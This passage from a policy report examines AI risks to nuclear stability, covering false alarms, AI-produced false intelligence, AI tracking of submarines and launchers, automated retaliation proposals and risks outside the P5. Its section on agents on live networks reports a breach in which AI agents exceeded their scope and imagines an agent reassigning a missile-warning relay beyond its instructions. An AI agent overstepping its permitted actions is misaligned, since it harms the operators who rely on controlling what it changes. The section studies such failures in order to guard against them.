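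Sagan also considers what would have happened if the Soviet training launch of March 1980 had come on the night of 3 June. The satellites and radars would have shown real missiles at the same moment as the false numbers appeared. The officers would then have lost their strongest reason for dismissing the alarm, which was that no sensor had detected any missiles.

### What 80 clean years prove

No nuclear-armed state has launched a weapon by accident in roughly 80 years, but by the 3/*n* rule, the yearly probability could still be nearly 4 per cent. At that rate, an 80-year period would have an average of about three accidental launches and a 5 per cent chance of none.

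Counting each nuclear-armed state separately does not lower the upper limit. The nine states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of about 500 years, which gives an upper limit of around 0.6 per cent a year for each state. The combined limit for all nine is about 5 per cent a year, slightly higher than the earlier limit.

The record is even less useful for judging a particular safeguard. The United States had no unauthorised launch in the 17 years before Kennedy ordered coded locks, and has had none in the 64 years since. The rule of three puts the yearly risk below about 18 per cent for the first period and below about 5 per cent for the second. The record would look the same whether the locks had cut the risk to a hundredth of its earlier level or done nothing.

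The false alarms are better evidence because they show the checks in use, but there are too few of them. Even if the checks stop only half of all such alarms, they have a one in 16 chance of stopping four in a row. The sample is also biased, since an alarm that had led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

All four alarms also came in peacetime. *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022) describes a growing consensus that nuclear war is most likely to begin with a regional conventional conflict. In such a conflict, officers would have more reason to believe a false warning, and real missiles might already be in the air.

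### What carries over to learned software

The most useful lesson for AI is to keep a separate route for sensor data to reach officers. In 1979 and 1980, SAC and the Pentagon could dismiss false attack warnings because some sensor data bypassed the faulty computers. This supports sending State A's raw satellite images to officers without passing them through the filter. If State A later adds learned software to that route to save time, it will lose much of the benefit.

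NORAD's experience also supports keeping test data off live systems and making test messages look different from warnings. These lessons apply directly to AI, and perhaps matter more there, because frequently updated software needs more testing.

Hart and Goldwater wanted to separate deciding whether an attack is under way from responding to it. They found wide agreement on this but almost no formal study of it. For AI, this would mean that the model assessing a warning should not also draft the leader's options, because the same error could then affect both.

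Other parts of the record apply less well to AI. In June 1980, the numbers on the screens were so erratic that officers quickly saw they were false. A filter trained on simulated attacks is more likely to raise an alarm when real events resemble one of those simulations. Its false alarms could therefore look like the one in November 1979, which was convincing because someone had designed the data to resemble an attack.

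Repairing a learned system is also different, because a bad score from State A's filter may have no single faulty part, whereas NORAD could replace a chip or rewrite a message format. But NORAD's engineers were not certain what had gone wrong either, even though people had written the software line by line. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the warning system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. NORAD could not reproduce the precise failure of November 1979, and the suspect chip did not fail again in later tests.

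Forden suggests that the Soviet command may have been unwilling to start a war based on a warning from a new and unusual system. Commanders would not have the same doubts about an AI system that had worked well for ten years, even if it had never encountered a similar event.

The officers of 1979 and 1980 also had regular practice at judging signals. They held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about 12 a day in the first half of 1980, nearly all about harmless events. A good AI filter would remove most of this work, which is the main reason to buy one, but it would also give officers much less practice at deciding that a signal is not an attack. State A could preserve some of that practice by having each shift judge a few of the hot spots the filter discarded, without seeing its scores.

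## Which risks and incentives lie outside the frameworks?

Officers dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by using sensors and procedures inside the warning system. Most of the AI frameworks also focus on that system and assume its owner wants to avoid mistakes. They leave out AI that works outside nuclear command, AI that is dangerous because it works well, and governments that might gain from taking more risk. The table lists the measures in the seven frameworks that come closest to addressing these gaps.

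| Danger | Closest measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI outside nuclear command misleads a leader | Bianco and Paul's signed official recordings; Wehsener and colleagues' limits on AI decision aids in disputed areas | Ordinary intelligence reports |
| AI finds a rival's submarines or mobile missiles | Su and colleagues' proposal that states jointly identify destabilising features of AI | Any actual limit on tracking |
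| An AI agent exceeds its instructions | Sisson's and Jiang's rules on AI cyberattacks; Wehsener and colleagues' incident teams | What agents may do on a state's own networks |
| A state wants an automated launch system | Pledges of human control | States that gain from not making the pledge |
| Rivals outside the P5 come into conflict | Su and colleagues' options for all governments | Measures suited to very short warning times |

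### What leaders believe before any warning

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear weapon components. The report was false, and its author had used AI to prepare it. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

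Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* adds, from CNN's account, that an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common guidelines for catching them.

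The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this. If the account is right, people were in the loop throughout. An analyst sent the report, commanders acted on it, and other officials caught the error late but in time. NC3 played no part, so a state could follow every framework's rules for nuclear command and still have the same near miss. Even Shanahan's disclosure rule would not have applied, because it covers assessments that support nuclear options, and this one supported a boarding.

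Shanahan argued in 2025 that indirect influence of this kind is harder to deal with than automated launch, which is well understood and relatively easy to prohibit. An error by an image-recognition tool or a language model used for planning can spread to other systems that rely on its output. He wants officials to map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to show the results to senior leaders. He accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from those of the pre-AI era, but he worries most about how the effects could compound.

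Suppose State A uses three AI tools outside nuclear command. One reads satellite photographs, one summarises intercepted messages and one forecasts State B's moves. Each makes an attack seem twice as likely as the evidence warrants. If State A's leader treats the tools as independent, the estimated chance of an attack rises about eightfold. On the original invented figures, an alarm confirmed by two fully independent channels has about a 50 per cent chance of being real. The misled leader would put that chance at almost 90 per cent, even though the satellites, the filter and the radar are working as before.

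Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment. In a June 2025 SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. A targeting tool that recommends destroying an Iskander launcher to protect an airfield may therefore be recommending an attack on nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer also warn that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

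The frameworks give the least coverage to the areas where the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks), Scharre and Depp list these areas as planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and say AI supported intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

Shanahan returned to the subject in a September 2026 speech in Washington, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*. He said the most consequential risks may come less from giving AI authority over nuclear weapons than from its growing ability to act on people's behalf, speed up decisions and shape "what commanders believe to be true". He also warned of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious than automation bias. The term suggests that people come to depend on a model for their whole picture of a situation, including which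 questions seem worth asking. The West Point cadets could catch bad advice by looking at the aircraft, but a leader in this position would be like a cadet who saw only a drawing of it made by the same AI.

Leaders have always depended on staff who choose what to show them. But separate agencies tend to make different mistakes, which gives leaders some protection, and that protection weakens if the agencies all use the same few AI models. The experiments on automation bias did not test for this effect. As a simple precaution, a few analysts could work without AI and brief the leader first, though this would be slower and they would miss things that the software finds.

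### AI that finds hidden weapons

Nuclear weapons on submarines and mobile missile launchers are the most likely to survive a first strike because they are hard to find. Shanahan considers the use of AI to track them especially destabilising. A state that fears losing these weapons may feel pressure to use them early.

Suppose State B has ten mobile launchers, and State A has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

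| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

State B can be confident that it could retaliate if the figure is 50 per cent, but not if it is 99 per cent. In the second case, it may start launching on warning or let junior officers decide when to fire. Either change would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

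Better testing does not remove this risk, which comes from the tracker's accuracy. Publishing a tested success rate of 99 per cent would probably frighten State B more than an untested boast would. Saltini and Pan's limit on accidental launches would not cover the risk either, since a launch State B ordered out of fear for its weapons would be deliberate.

States could agree not to track each other's submarines in certain waters, but the sensors used for tracking also help protect ships from attack. Limits on tracking launchers are also difficult, because software that counts launchers for a treaty could also locate them for a strike. Shanahan lists monitoring and verifying arms control among AI's possible benefits.

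There are good technical reasons to doubt that AI will soon make submarine tracking reliable. Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies rely heavily on sound, which bends with changes in temperature and pressure. AI can pick a faint signal out of the noise only if the signal reaches a sensor. It also needs training data, and recordings of a rival's newest submarines trying to hide are scarce.

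False positives also make submarines hard to find. If State A divides an ocean into a million squares and its software wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 1,000 squares, it will have about 1,000 false contacts, while State B may have four submarines at sea. State A's ships and aircraft would have to sort through the contacts before the submarines moved on. On land, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour can be 25 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight arrives. An attacker would also have to destroy almost all of the launchers and submarines at about the same time, which is far harder than following one of them for a day.

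These doubts make a successful first strike unlikely, but they may not reassure State B, which cannot inspect State A's tracker and may assume the worst. Rivals' statements about their plans can add to the fear. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly using AI in "left of launch" work, meaning predicting a missile launch and disabling the weapon or its supporting systems beforehand. The article's tone is openly alarmed, and it draws on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of what the military wants than of what its systems can do.

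A state without nuclear weapons can damage a nuclear power's arsenal in a conventional war, as Ukraine did in June 2025. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) describes how Ukraine used 117 drones, trained with AI, against Russian airfields. An estimated 10 to 13 of the bombers they disabled could carry nuclear weapons. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but there was no such outcry from officials. The attack also shows the risk of leaving bombers where satellites can see them, which is one way to reassure a rival during a false alarm. It is not evidence that AI can find hidden weapons, because the bombers were parked on airfields.

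### Agents on live networks

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is direct evidence that AI agents can exceed their scope on a live network. It is weaker evidence about military systems, because nuclear command networks are more isolated than a public website and often run on older equipment. One incident in an exercise is also not enough to estimate how often agents exceed their scope during routine work.

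The frameworks that come closest to this problem focus on attacks against a rival, but an agent could also cause trouble on its own side. Suppose State A uses an agent to manage satellite communications during a conventional war. The agent is told to free capacity for drone video, so it reassigns a relay that also carries missile-warning data. State A's officers lose part of their coverage and suspect that State B has attacked a satellite. A rule against attacking nuclear command would not apply, because the agent has not attacked anything. An air gap around the launch equipment would not help either.

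Denying the agent permission to change that relay would prevent the mistake, but someone must first know that the relay carries warning data. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that even the most comprehensive descriptions of NC3 leave out many of the systems connected to it.

Agents also do so much work that even rare errors happen regularly. If an agent exceeds its scope once in 100,000 tasks and State A's agents perform 10,000 tasks a day, an incident will occur about every ten days. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 300,000 trials without an error to show that the error rate is no higher than that. State A could require a person to approve every action, but it would then lose most of the speed that makes agents attractive. It would be more practical to require approval only for changes to shared equipment, and to make those changes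 easy to undo. Shanahan leaves open whether agents can ever be safe enough for nuclear command.

### Why a state might want automation

The best-known American case for automated retaliation is Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019), by US deterrence experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They argue that newer weapons leave the president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give orders. An enemy that noticed this might be tempted to strike first. They therefore suggest that the United States may need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes them as saying that the system would have "predetermined response decisions" and would itself detect, decide and direct.

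The Soviet Dead Hand was more limited. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction* that once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. Sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. If it detected an explosion and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who still made the final decision.

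A system that responded to warnings of incoming missiles would be far more dangerous. Given the earlier figures for the fault that State A's satellites and radar share, such a system would start a nuclear war about once every 20 years.

The best argument for a system like the Soviet one is that a leader who is sure their country would still retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on warning. But submarines can already give a leader that confidence without software that can start a war. The argument becomes stronger if a rival learns to find the submarines, so better submarine tracking could increase demand for automation.

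Lowther and McGiffin's proposal drew criticism. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank, called AI in NC3 a bad idea. Another reply, in War on the Rocks, asked for a debate that went beyond "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) acknowledged that the interest had been mostly critical and said the proposal's provocative title was meant to draw readers to the subject. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the more serious objections: such a system could malfunction, attackers could hack it, it might act too fast for anyone to correct it, and there is little data on nuclear war to train it with.

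Five years later, in the War on the Rocks article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin renewed their case, citing China's nuclear build-up, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's growing arsenal. They now described the 2019 proposal as an "artificial intelligence-enabled" command system. This phrase is looser and could also cover software that only helps a president decide.

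Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different motive, coercion. If two states can both retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicidal, so the threat is hard to believe. Giving the decision to a machine could make the threat more believable. This is usually compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving that driver unable to swerve.

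They tested this idea in three experiments with British participants. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version the threat is ordinary, while in the other, AI will automatically carry out the nuclear launch if Russia's early-warning systems detect the attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order.

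| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Up about 12 percentage points | Strong opposition to defying it rose from 10.9% to 20% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Up | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

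Neither effect was statistically significant in all three studies. Oddly, the politicians became more cautious even though they did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down when facing an unprecedented machine. Each politician also saw both versions, which could have encouraged them to give different answers. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the results were less consistent than that.

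The experiments also made the threat easier to believe than it would be in reality, because participants knew that intelligence agencies had confirmed it. The experiments measured only how the target reacts, not whether a leader would give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz think most leaders would not. They think the temptation is strongest for a state that fears an attack on its leadership, expects to lose a conventional war quickly or is already losing one.

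A state that uses the risk of accidental war as leverage has no reason to reduce it, yet most of the frameworks' measures assume that states want to. In the first experiment, participants thought an accidental nuclear attack was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation, and a leader seeking leverage might welcome that fear. Such a leader would also want to advertise the automated system, whereas a state trying to reassure its rivals has to prove that it has none. Both claims are hard to verify because software is hard to inspect, so a state could bluff about a system it had never built.

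A pledge of human control has some value here, because a leader who has made one would find it harder to threaten automation convincingly. Russia, the state in the experiment, has made no such pledge.

### The states outside the P5

Most of the frameworks are for the P5 or a smaller group, and some of the research behind policy is narrower still. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) covered only the United States, Russia and China, at the request of the US State Department's arms control bureau. There is a reasonable case for starting with these countries. The United States and Russia have most of the world's nuclear weapons, American and Chinese companies lead in AI, and three governments can agree more easily than nine.

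Measures designed for other nuclear-armed states may not fit India and Pakistan. Warning times there are so short that safeguards would have to work earlier, for instance by keeping nuclear-capable missiles away from the border and out of conventional battles. The two countries already notify each other of ballistic missile tests and could extend the arrangement to cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to acknowledge it.

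AI has already complicated a crisis between India and Pakistan without being used in nuclear command. Wan describes how, in May 2025, mainstream media in both countries broadcast AI-generated stories about successful strikes and captured territory. India's chief of defence staff said that the armed forces had to put considerable effort into countering false reports. There is no evidence that the fakes brought either country close to using nuclear weapons, but Wan warns that a more successful campaign could mislead leaders about the fighting. The signed official recordings that Bianco and Paul propose would probably help, although they wrote their guardrails for three Western states.

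Tracking also threatens small arsenals more. If a rival has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each submarine, a state with four at sea has about a 6 per cent chance of losing them all, compared with 50 per cent for a state with one. India has to consider China as well as Pakistan, so better Chinese tracking could lead India to expand its forces, and Pakistan might respond. An agreement between the United States and China about their own forces would not prevent this.

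North Korea may have the strongest motive to automate, because it has good reason to fear an attack on its leadership. A 2022 law allows pre-emptive nuclear use, including against a non-nuclear state acting "in collusion" with a nuclear-armed one. The law also calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean standing orders to officers rather than software, but outsiders cannot tell. A false report of a strike on Pyongyang could trigger such an order. North Korea is unlikely to join any of these frameworks soon, so South Korea and the United States may be able to reduce the risk more by avoiding exercises and cyber operations that look like attacks on the North's leadership.

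Israel could not join a framework for nuclear-armed states without acknowledging that it has nuclear weapons. It could still apply the same safeguards to all of its missile-warning and military decision-support software, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Other governments could make this easier by writing the technical standards to apply to all warning systems.
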